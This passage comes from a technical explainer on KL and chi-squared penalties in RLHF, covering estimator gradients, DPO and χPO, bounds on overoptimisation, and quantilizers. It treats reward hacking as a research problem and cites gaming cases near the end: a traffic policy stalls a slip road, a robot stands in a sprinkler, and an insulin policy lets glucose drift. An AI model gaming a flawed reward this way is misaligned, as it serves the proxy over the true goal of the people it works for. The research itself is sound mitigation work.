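The policy affects the average in two ways. It determines how often each output is sampled, and it appears in the formula for each output's value. When the software differentiates the loss, it captures only the second effect. For k1 this effect averages to zero, because probabilities must sum to 1 and raising some means lowering others. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. In the reward it gives the correct gradient, because the training algorithm accounts for the first effect.

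In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that using the k3 estimator in the loss penalises the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged under the reference. They call this effect incidental. Multiplying k3's extra term, 1/ρ − 1, by any number leaves the estimate correct on average but scales the penalty by that number.

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly the correct gradient and k3 in the loss push back on each output. If ρ is the output's probability divided by its probability under the reference, the correct push is proportional to log ρ and k3's is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ. The two nearly agree when ρ is close to 1. If an output has become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference, the correct push is 6.9 and k3's is 0.999. If it has become 1,000 times less likely, they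 are −6.9 and −999. So k3 pushes back much less than the correct gradient on outputs that have become much more likely, as overrated responses do.

The error greatly increases D's share in the four-response example. If training treats each response as a single choice and reaches the optimum for the reversed penalty, D's share is 63% instead of 1.5% at β = 2, and 82% instead of 16% at β = 1.

k3 can fail even as an estimate of the divergence. Liu and colleagues sampled from a narrow bell curve and estimated its divergence from a wide one in four runs of 10,000 samples each. The true value was 1.13. k1 gave 1.13 after rounding in every run, while k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98. The variance of k3 is infinite here because rare samples have enormous values of 1/ρ.

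In text, each token affects the ones that follow, which creates a further problem. If an unusual first word leads the policy into a passage where every later word is also unlikely under the reference, the first word should bear part of the penalty for that passage. Tang and Munos show that penalising each token in the loss leaves out this part, even if the gradient for each token taken alone is correct. Penalising each token for its own log ratio plus those of all later tokens gives the full gradient.

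### Do the wrong gradients matter in practice?

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems, using rewards from programs that checked the answer and its format. They compared training with no penalty against training with each estimator in the loss, using β = 0.5 in the main runs. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

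| | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general | 7B, maths | 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No penalty | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

As the theory predicts, training with k1 in the loss looked almost the same as training with no penalty. In the larger model, the policy trained with k1 even drifted further from the reference late in training. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference than with k3, and its rewards varied less.

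The version with the correct gradient scored slightly lower than k3, by at least a point, in three of the four benchmark columns, and both scored far below training with no penalty. This is not surprising, because a program that checks answers makes few mistakes for a penalty to guard against, so the benchmarks mostly measure how much each penalty held back a useful change.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, got a result more favourable to the correct gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, using values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, training was sometimes unstable. With k3 in the reward, it collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward performed better. At β = 0.05, it raised Qwen's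 scores relative to k3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike the training data, and Llama's by 16% and 4%.

The two studies may disagree because they implemented the correct gradient differently. Liu and colleagues proved that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward when the whole response is treated as a single action. When the penalty applies to each token, k2 in the loss ignores each token's effect on later tokens, while the version Shah and colleagues put in the reward includes it. The studies' main comparisons also used values of β that differed by a factor of ten.

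Shah and colleagues also found that larger values of β lowered performance, which the formula for π* may explain. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 1 this factor is 2.7, so a model that solves a problem half the time can reach only 73%. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million, and the penalty hardly limits accuracy.

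Neither study tested how well each version protects against a faulty surrogate, since both used automatic checks as the reward. But they show that the β in a configuration file can mean quite different things. Interpreting a reported KL penalty of 0.1 also requires knowing which estimator the code used and where the code applied it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for π* in reverse. Solving it for the score gives

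s(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. The usual model of labellers' choices depends only on this difference in scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore replaces the difference with β times the difference in log density ratios and fits the policy directly to the choices. DPO uses no separate reward model and draws no samples from the policy during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model.

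For example, labellers who follow the usual model prefer C to B 73% of the time, because their scores differ by 1. With β = 1, DPO fits these choices by multiplying the reference's odds of C over B by 2.7, the same factor as in the table for the KL-penalised policy. With β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4. DPO still has a surrogate, because β times the policy's log density ratio now serves as the score. If no comparison includes D, the loss does not directly constrain D's probability, which depends on how the policy generalises from the other responses.

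## Why does staying near the data protect the true objective?

A policy near the reference should do well on the true objective because the surrogate's error is small on average under the reference, and a policy that has moved only a little can't put much probability on the few outputs where the error is large. The formula for π* doesn't show this, since it only gives the effect of a KL penalty on the policy. Several inequalities make the argument precise, under different assumptions about the errors.

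### From the reference's average to the policy's

Write e for the error on an output, meaning its surrogate score minus its true value, and ρ for its density ratio. An average under the policy is the same as an average under the reference with each output weighted by ρ:

E_π[e] = E_ref[ρ × e]

Statisticians call this a *change of measure*. Since ρ averages 1 under the reference, the mean error grows by

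E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = Cov_ref(ρ, e)

The mean error therefore grows only if the policy favours outputs that the surrogate overrates. In the four-response example, where only D's score is wrong, the KL-penalised policy with β = 2 raises the mean error from 0.01 to 0.16. Moving some probability from A to B would leave the mean error unchanged.

Nobody can compute this covariance without knowing the true objective. But any upper limit on it gives a lower limit on the true improvement, because

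true gain = surrogate gain − growth in mean error

### A bound for errors with finite variance

A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The standard deviation of ρ under the reference is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, written χ² below. So

growth in mean error ≤ SD(e) × √χ²

where SD(e) is the standard deviation of the error under the reference. The only assumption about the errors is that their variance is finite.

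In the example, SD(e) is 0.35. At β = 2 the chi-squared divergence is 0.33, so the mean error can grow by at most 0.20. The surrogate score rose by 0.33, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.13, and the actual gain was 0.18. At β = 1 the chi-squared divergence is 25, so the mean error can grow by up to 1.75. The surrogate score rose by only 1.34, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed, and the true value fell by 0.39.

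### A bound for errors with Gaussian-like tails

The derivation of π* also showed that no policy's penalised objective can exceed β log Z. Put λ times the error in place of the surrogate score, set β to 1, and write K for the policy's KL divergence. The result is the *Donsker–Varadhan inequality*, which holds for every positive λ:

λ E_π[e] − K ≤ log E_ref[exp(λe)]

To be useful, it needs a limit on the right-hand side. Suppose the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's with scale σ. Formally, after subtracting the mean error, the right-hand side is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Then

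growth in mean error ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, which gives

growth in mean error ≤ σ√(2K)

With σ = 1, the mean error can grow by at most 2 under a divergence budget of K = 2 nats, and by at most 4 under K = 8. The growth reaches these limits if the errors are normal and the policy tilts directly towards them.

The scale σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. D's error occurs once in a thousand outputs, so it adds little to the variance, but σ must be at least 2.96 to cover it. At β = 2, the KL bound is therefore 1.27, far above the chi-squared bound of 0.20. With normal errors, the KL bound is tighter. A policy that tilts towards those errors with K = 2 has a chi-squared divergence of 54, so the chi-squared bound allows the error to grow by 7.3, while the KL bound allows 2.

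### The same budget limits the benefit

Nothing in these derivations requires e to be an error. If the true value has Gaussian-like tails of scale σ under the reference, the same steps show that

true gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves this ceiling for any reward and points out that a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. With σ = 1, a policy within 2 nats of the reference can be at most 2 points better than it, and a policy within 8 nats at most 4 points better. A budget that limits the harm from errors therefore also limits the benefit, even if the surrogate is perfect.

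Best-of-n comes close to this ceiling when scores are normal. With 16 samples it gains 1.77 standard deviations, and the ceiling at its divergence is 1.92. With 1,000 samples it gains 3.24 out of a possible 3.44. A better optimiser could therefore gain little more at the same divergence. A better reference would help more, because the ceiling is higher if the reference's outputs vary more in quality, or if it produces excellent outputs more often than a normal distribution would. For one class of heavier tails, Mroueh shows that the ceiling rises to σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how heavy the tail is. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the ceiling is 3 at K = 2 and 8 at K = 8.

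Harm and benefit both grow with √K, so a larger divergence budget K need not make things worse under Gaussian assumptions. Suppose the surrogate is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normal with variance 1. The policy with the highest surrogate score at divergence K gains 1.41√(2K) on the surrogate, and the error can account for at most √(2K) of that. The true gain is therefore guaranteed to be at least 0.41√(2K), and is actually 0.71√(2K). A policy can end up worse than the reference only if its surrogate gain is smaller than σ√(2K), where σ is the scale of the errors, or if the errors have heavier tails than the bound assumes.

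Mroueh also derives a ceiling that eventually falls. The derivation starts from the assumption that the surrogate overrates outputs by at least δ times the divergence, for some constant δ, and subtracts this minimum from the original ceiling. The two terms use the divergences of different policies, one optimal for the surrogate and the other for the true objective. If both divergences equal K, the ceiling is σ√(2K) − δK. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, it peaks at 1 when K = 2 and returns to 0 at K = 8. This matches the shape of overoptimisation, but Mroueh assumes the growing overestimate and doesn't explain where it comes from.

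### A guarantee from correlation

Engineers rarely know the distribution of a surrogate's errors, but they may have some idea of how well it tracks the truth on ordinary outputs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between the surrogate and the true objective under the reference, and require only that r is positive. Measure each gain in standard deviations of the quantity concerned under the reference. Their theorem is then

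true gain ≥ (1/r) × [surrogate gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

The proof uses Cauchy–Schwarz again. It rescales both objectives to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and treats the surrogate minus r times the truth as the error. The error has variance 1 − r², so its average can grow by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

If r = 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. With a surrogate gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at a divergence of 2.78. At a divergence of 4 it is (1 − 0.6 × √4)/0.8 = −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

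The divergence is harmful here because it rose without any increase in the surrogate score. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the surrogate gain can be at most √χ², so at a divergence of 4 it could have been 2, with a guaranteed true gain of 1. The guarantee depends on how much surrogate score the policy gains for its divergence, and is positive only if that gain is more than √(1 − r²) of its maximum, which is 60% when r = 0.8 and about 95% when r = 0.3. For normal scores and r = 0.8, best-of-16 meets this condition, with a guaranteed gain of 0.19, but best-of-100 falls far short, with a lower bound of −2.1.

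Laidlaw and colleagues show that a worse surrogate lowers the highest guarantee available at a given divergence, even though its smaller r makes the factor 1/r larger. That guarantee is √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which falls as r falls.

They also prove that a low average error implies a high correlation. If the surrogate's mean squared error under the reference is at most a fraction ε of the true objective's variance, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. In the four-response example, ε is 0.25, so r must be at least 0.75, and it is 0.87.

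The theorem can greatly understate the improvement that is possible. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy beats the reference on both objectives, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement in the true objective for any policy. In their case for r = 0.5, the reference gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise on two-thirds of prompts. The good answer has a true value of 1 and a surrogate score of 1, and the bad one has a true value of −1 and a surrogate score of 0. On the other prompts, the only possible answer has a true value of 0 and a surrogate score of −1. Always giving the good answer raises the true objective by 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem guarantees only that it won't fall by more than 0.60.

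Yet on the prompts where the policy has a choice, the surrogate ranks the answers perfectly. The overall correlation is only 0.5 because it also reflects differences between prompts, which the policy can't change. A correlation pooled over many prompts can therefore be misleading when the theorem is applied to a language model.

### The penalty as a worst case

Each of these lower limits can also serve as an objective to maximise. *Pessimism* means judging a policy by the lowest true value that the evidence leaves plausible. Suppose we know only that, under the reference, the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of at most σ. The worst error is then proportional to ρ − 1, so it overrates exactly the outputs that the policy has made more common. With this error, the policy's true value is its surrogate score minus σ√χ². Penalising √χ² with strength σ is therefore the same as assuming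 the worst about the errors.

The ordinary KL penalty has a similar interpretation. If the average of exp(e/β) under the reference is at most 1 for an error e, then Donsker–Varadhan with λ = 1/β bounds the mean error under the policy by βK. The error β log ρ meets this condition and reaches the bound, so the usual penalised objective, the surrogate score minus βK, is the worst-case true value over all such errors.

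In that set, errors of size x or more can have a total reference probability of at most exp(−x/β). An error of 11 on an output with probability 0.001 is in the set only if β is at least 1.6, and the true value in the example peaked near β = 1.8. But Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries, with scores scaled to a variance of 1. At that setting, overestimates of a full standard deviation would have to occur less than once in 20,000 outputs. A reward model that disagrees with a gold model on a quarter of pairs is far less accurate than that. Penalties used in practice are therefore too weak to protect against the worst case, and they work only if real errors are less adversarial than the worst ones in the set.

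In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply the same idea to correlation. They train the policy to maximise its value under the worst possible true objective that has correlation r with the surrogate. The minimum in this *max-min* problem has an exact formula.

Rescale both objectives as before. The truth is then r times the surrogate plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the surrogate. Let g be the surrogate gain. Of the total divergence χ², the policy needs g² to achieve that gain, and the remaining χ² − g² is movement that the surrogate gain does not require. The unknown part can punish only this remaining movement, so

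true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For r = 0.8 and g = 1, the max-min formula gives a guarantee of 0.8 at a divergence of 1, compared with 0.5 from Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. The unknown part has no effect at that point because no divergence is left over. At a divergence of 4, the max-min formula gives −0.24 and the theorem gives −0.25. Both guarantees reach zero at a divergence of 2.78. In general, the two formulas agree on whether a policy with a positive surrogate gain is guaranteed to improve, but the max-min formula gives a better estimate of how much.

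In the four-response example it is almost exact:

| β | Guarantee from SD of errors | Guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues | Max-min guarantee | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | −0.41 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.39 |

The match is this close because the true objective in the example is nearly the worst possible. The surrogate is wrong only on D, the response whose probability rises by the largest factor.

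Earlier work had linked penalties to worst cases, but mostly where the reward in each situation can be wrong independently of the others. Liu and colleagues explain that a fixed correlation ties the errors together, so they can't all take their worst values at once, which makes the worst case less extreme. If the true objective is known to be a weighted sum of particular features, such as commute time and acceleration in a traffic simulator, they narrow the set of candidate objectives further by considering only possible weights for those features. The worst-case weights show which features a policy neglects. In their tests, this version lost some of its advantage when the true objective included features that were missing during training.

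In five test environments, including a language model, Liu and colleagues' policies had higher worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar true returns. The higher worst-case returns are expected, since Liu and colleagues' method maximises them. The choice of r, the assumed correlation, is a weaker point. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood-glucose control. But for any fixed policy that raises the surrogate score, assuming a larger r raises the worst-case return, so a high worst-case return is not evidence that the assumed r is right.

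### Capping the density ratio

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) limits the density ratio of every output instead of an average. A *q-quantilizer* ranks actions by the surrogate and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would instead imitate the most profitable tenth of ordinary trades.

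No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If every action has a hidden cost c that is zero or positive, the change of measure gives

E_π[c] = E_ref[ρ × c] ≤ (1/q) × E_ref[c]

If ordinary traders cause a crash once in a million trades, the 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. This bound holds without any assumption about the variance or tails of the cost.

*When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two further results of Taylor's. First, if only the average hidden cost under the reference is known, a policy's largest density ratio limits how good its guarantee can be, because the whole cost might fall on the action with that ratio. Second, among policies with the same cap on this ratio, the quantilizer gets the highest surrogate score, since it raises the best-scoring actions to the cap and gives the others zero probability.

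In the four-response example, the top tenth of the reference's outputs consists of C and D. A 0.1-quantilizer returns C 99% of the time and D 1% of the time. Its true value is 1.93, close to the best possible value of 2, and its mean error is exactly ten times the reference's. Like the quantilizer, best-of-10 makes no output more than ten times as likely as under the reference, but it returns C only 64% of the time. A small KL divergence does not imply a small density ratio. The quantilizer's KL divergence is 2.3 nats, while the KL-penalised policy with β = 1 has a divergence of only 0.91 nats but makes D 158 times as likely as under the reference.

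The quantilizer's guarantee holds only if all hidden effects are costs. If some actions have large hidden benefits and others have equally large hidden costs, the two can cancel in the reference's average, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful actions. *When to use quantilization* argues that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference has a guarantee. If the possible loss is bounded, plain maximisation of the surrogate may be better. Quantilizers suit the case in between, where actions can be much worse than they look but not much better, and the people who supplied the examples rarely take the harmful ones.

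Repeated decisions weaken the cap. Ten choices, each with q = 0.5, can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as likely, which matters if the harm depends on the whole sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time.

### Assumptions the guarantees share

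Every guarantee here requires the policy to avoid outputs the reference never produces. The data place no limit on the surrogate's errors on such outputs, and Liu and colleagues note that the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. Language models formally satisfy this condition, but the density ratios can still be enormous.

The guarantees also depend on a property of the errors under the reference, such as their standard deviation, tail scale, correlation with the truth or average harm. A test set used to estimate this property can miss rare errors, just as the training data can. If the test set doesn't contain D, the measured error is zero, and the bound wrongly implies that every policy is safe. A test set also can't reveal errors in the labels. If the surrogate was trained on another model's outputs, its error on that data may not match its error under the reference.

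For tasks with many steps, the divergence has to compare the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there over a whole episode. Comparing their choices one step at a time is not enough. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of taking an irreversible action at each step, and the optimised policy has a 0.2% chance. The KL divergence is less than 0.0004 nats per step, but over 1,000 steps the chance of taking the action at least once rises from 63% to 86%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on single-step choices can guarantee an improvement in general. They also show that the two kinds of divergence coincide when a language model gives one answer to one prompt, but this case does not cover an assistant that holds long conversations or uses tools.

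## Which divergence should be penalised?

The guarantees so far use two divergences, KL and chi-squared, but most RLHF code penalises only KL. The choice matters most for outputs that have become much more likely than under the reference, because KL grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared grows in proportion to the ratio itself.

### The cost of a large density ratio

If a policy is optimal for some penalty, moving a little probability from output b to output a can't improve the objective. The gain in score must equal the rise in the penalty. For an f-divergence, this gives

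s(a) − s(b) = β × [f′(ρ(a)) − f′(ρ(b))]

for any two outputs that the policy still produces, where ρ is the density ratio and f′ is the derivative of f. For KL, f′ is log ρ plus a constant. For half the chi-squared divergence, it is ρ − 1. The penalty in this section is β times half the chi-squared divergence, because the half simplifies the algebra.

This condition limits how large any ratio can be. The ratios average 1 under the reference, so at least one output has a ratio of 1 or less. If the highest and lowest scores differ by R, no ratio can exceed exp(R/β) under the KL penalty, or 1 + R/β under the chi-squared penalty.

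| R/β | Highest possible ratio, KL | Highest possible ratio, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 148 | 6 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 20 | 485 million | 21 |

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves similar limits for a *mixed* penalty, β times the sum of KL and half of chi-squared. The chi-squared part keeps each output's probability to at most about 1 + R/β times its reference probability. The KL part keeps it from falling far below exp(−R/β) times the reference probability, whereas chi-squared alone can reduce it to exactly zero.

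### The four-response example again

The chi-squared penalty also has an exact solution, which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β)

λ is set so that the probabilities sum to 1. An output that scores below λ gets zero probability, and above λ the density ratio rises linearly with the score. In the four-response example, A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 2, which match their true values, and D has a score of 6 but a true value of −5.

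| β | A | B | C | D | Average surrogate score | Average true value | True value with KL at the same β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.3% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 45% | 37% | 17% | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 25% | 0.6% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 0.504 | 0% | 60% | 39% | 1.2% | 1.45 | 1.32 | −4.66 |
| 0.104 | 0% | 0% | 95% | 4.8% | 2.19 | 1.66 | −5.00 |
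| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 41% | 3.62 | −0.84 | −5.00 |

Under the chi-squared penalty, the true value peaks at 1.66, where B's probability reaches zero, compared with about 0.68 under KL. With KL, D's 4-point advantage over C multiplies its odds relative to C by exp(4/β). With chi-squared at β = 0.104, D's density ratio is only five times C's, so the policy can move almost all its probability to C before D becomes common. Chi-squared still allows overoptimisation, and the policy is worse than the reference when β is below about 0.02.

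The same β means different amounts of caution under the two penalties, so it is fairer to compare policies with equal surrogate scores. The KL policy with β = 1 and the chi-squared policy with β = 0.166 both score 1.84 on the surrogate, but the KL policy has a true value of 0.10 and the chi-squared policy 1.50.

This example is designed to favour chi-squared. Its one bad response is very rare and has an extreme score, while the best response is fairly common. If D is made ten times as common and C correspondingly less common, chi-squared's advantage shrinks. The reference is then worth 0.43, the best KL policy 0.435 and the best chi-squared policy 0.67.

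The result reverses if the surrogate is wrong about different outputs. Suppose labellers overrate C, which is really worth −1, and D is really worth its score of 6. At the same surrogate score of 1.84, the KL policy is worth 0.98 and the chi-squared policy −0.22, which is below the reference's 0.21. Chi-squared favours high-scoring outputs that are already fairly common, so it helps when the surrogate is right about those and wrong about the rare ones.

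Even in the original example, the chi-squared penalty is not the best method. Best-of-16 reaches a true value of 1.70 and the 0.1-quantilizer reaches 1.93, because both use only the ranking of the scores.

### χPO, a small change to DPO

DPO trains a policy directly on labellers' choices by treating β log ρ as the score of a response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues' method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), uses β(ρ + log ρ) instead. This changes one line of code, plus a step that clips extreme score differences. With β = 0.1, suppose one response has a ratio ρ of 1 and another should score one point higher. DPO must give the second response a ratio of 22,026, while χPO gives it a ratio of 8.8.

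The new score comes from solving the mixed penalty's optimum for s, just as DPO's comes from solving the KL optimum. Huang and colleagues needed the KL part because pure chi-squared can set a response's probability to zero, and then its score can't be recovered from the policy. Any weight on the KL part above 0 and up to 1 leaves their guarantee unchanged.

The guarantee compares χPO with any other policy one might have wanted. Let C be that policy's coverage, the average density ratio over its own outputs. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the learned score differences on pairs of responses from the reference. Up to constants, χPO falls short of the comparison policy by at most

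√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

The second term is the performance lost to caution, and the third is the performance lost to overoptimisation. The third term stays small because the chi-squared bound limits growth in the surrogate's mean error to about ε√χ², while the penalty subtracts βχ²/2. The first exceeds the second by at most ε²/(2β), however far the policy moves. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because the chi-squared divergence can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

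Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √(C × ε²). The error ε² is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so the number needed for χPO depends on how well the data cover one good policy, even if a few others are badly covered. DPO's guarantees instead depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

The best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. If β is set without knowing C, the shortfall grows in proportion to C instead of √C. The full bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of true rewards. This factor is about 7.4 for R = 1 and about 163,000 for R = 6. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the usual model of labellers' choices and note that it also appears in earlier work.

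That model assumes that every response has a single underlying score. If preferences can be circular, so that people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the aim becomes finding a policy that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering one such policy well is then not enough, because for any method and any amount of data there is a case with a substantial shortfall.

They also give an example meant to show that DPO can fail whatever the value of β. One safe response has a reference probability of 1/2 and a value of 1/2. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One rare response has a value of 1, while the other and all remaining responses have a value of 0. For large n, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then mistake the worthless one for the good one.

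With the KL penalty, the odds of the wrong response against the safe one are exp(1/(2β))/n. These odds equal 1 at β = 1/(2 log n), so the policy chooses the wrong response more often than the safe one when β is smaller than that. This argument covers only small values of β, and Huang and colleagues refer to a more elaborate example for larger ones.

In the simple example, choosing β well largely fixes the KL penalty's poor performance. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.109, the KL policy returns the safe response 98% of the time and falls short of always returning it by about 0.01. The best mixed penalty has a shortfall of about 0.0003. The two penalties differ more when β is poorly chosen. At β = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.34 with KL and 0.0004 with the mixed penalty.

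Their experiment on summaries of Reddit posts gave a similar result. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with each method and had GPT-4o compare the resulting summaries with a baseline's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won, averaged over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
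| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual DPO setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. DPO does much worse with more training or a smaller β. Some of this difference is expected, because χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the full KL penalty, so the same β restrains it more. The table also has no DPO runs with β above 0.05, which might have degraded less over several passes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a bad setting harms χPO less than DPO, but not the claim that χPO produces better summaries when both are well tuned.

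### Chi-squared at sampling time

The chi-squared solution can also replace best-of-n, with no training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues call this method InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N responses from the reference, gives each a score s, and finds the λ that makes the average of max(0, (s − λ)/β) equal to 1. It then goes through responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to this quantity, and returns the first one accepted.

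This is practical because the density ratios have a low upper bound. The method needs roughly R/β draws, up to a logarithmic factor, while sampling from the KL solution in the same way can take about exp(R/β). At R/β = 10, these are about 10 and 22,000 draws, respectively.

In best-of-n, the number of draws also sets the degree of caution. InferenceTimePessimism sets caution with a separate parameter, β, so the number of draws, N, controls only how closely the samples follow the intended distribution. Its shortfall has the same three-term bound as χPO's, except that ε² is the surrogate's ordinary mean squared error under the reference. With the right β, the shortfall matches the lower bound for any method, ¼√(C × ε²), up to a constant factor.

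Best-of-n can't match that limit in general. When C is close to 1, its worst-case shortfall is at least about ε^(2/3), even with the best n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if ε is 0.01, this bound is about 0.046, compared with 0.01 for the chi-squared method. But best-of-n is also close to optimal if no response is much more likely under the good policy than under the reference.

The bound for InferenceTimePessimism does not get worse as N grows, but its actual performance may still fall if it started out better than the bound.

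Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU), with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini. In each pair, the first number is for InferenceTimePessimism and the second is for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
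|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism was ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons, and where it was behind, the gap was less than one point. Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences are not statistically significant. They also chose the best β for their own method but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n, which may already be overoptimising at that value. They suggest that tasks with right-or-wrong answers favour best-of-n. A policy that spreads its probability over the correct answers, in proportion to their probability under the reference policy, makes all of them more likely by the same factor, and best-of-n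 is near-optimal in that case.

### Penalising actions or the situations they lead to

A penalty on single actions can miss a large change over a whole episode, as in the example of the irreversible action. It can also miss a large change that builds up through gradual drift in the situations a policy reaches.

For example, suppose a controller is meant to keep a quantity near zero. At each step the quantity loses 1% of its value, and the controller adds a random amount with standard deviation 1. A new policy adds 0.1 more on average. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is 0.005 nats per step. But the extra 0.1 per step accumulates until the quantity averages 10, which is 1.4 times its standard deviation. The divergence between the long-run distributions of the quantity is 1 nat, 200 times the divergence for a single action.

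Laidlaw and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The true objective was the patient's health, and the surrogate prioritised the cost of insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, so its actions looked normal, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

Their remedy is to penalise the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Because nobody can compute these distributions directly in a large environment, they train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the new policy's situations and actions from the reference's. A well-trained discriminator's output approximates the log density ratio, which the training code uses to reduce the reward for unusual situations. The algorithm alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy.

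The experiments covered four environments besides a language model. In the traffic simulator, the surrogate is average speed and the true objective is short commutes. Without a penalty, the policy stops a car on a motorway slip road, which keeps the motorway fast but leaves the cars behind it waiting indefinitely. The pandemic simulator's surrogate omits the political cost of restrictions. In the gridworld, a robot earns surrogate reward for watering tomatoes, but also for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. People wrote these four surrogates by hand, so the results concern flawed objectives in general more than learned ones.

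The table gives the median true return over five seeds at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
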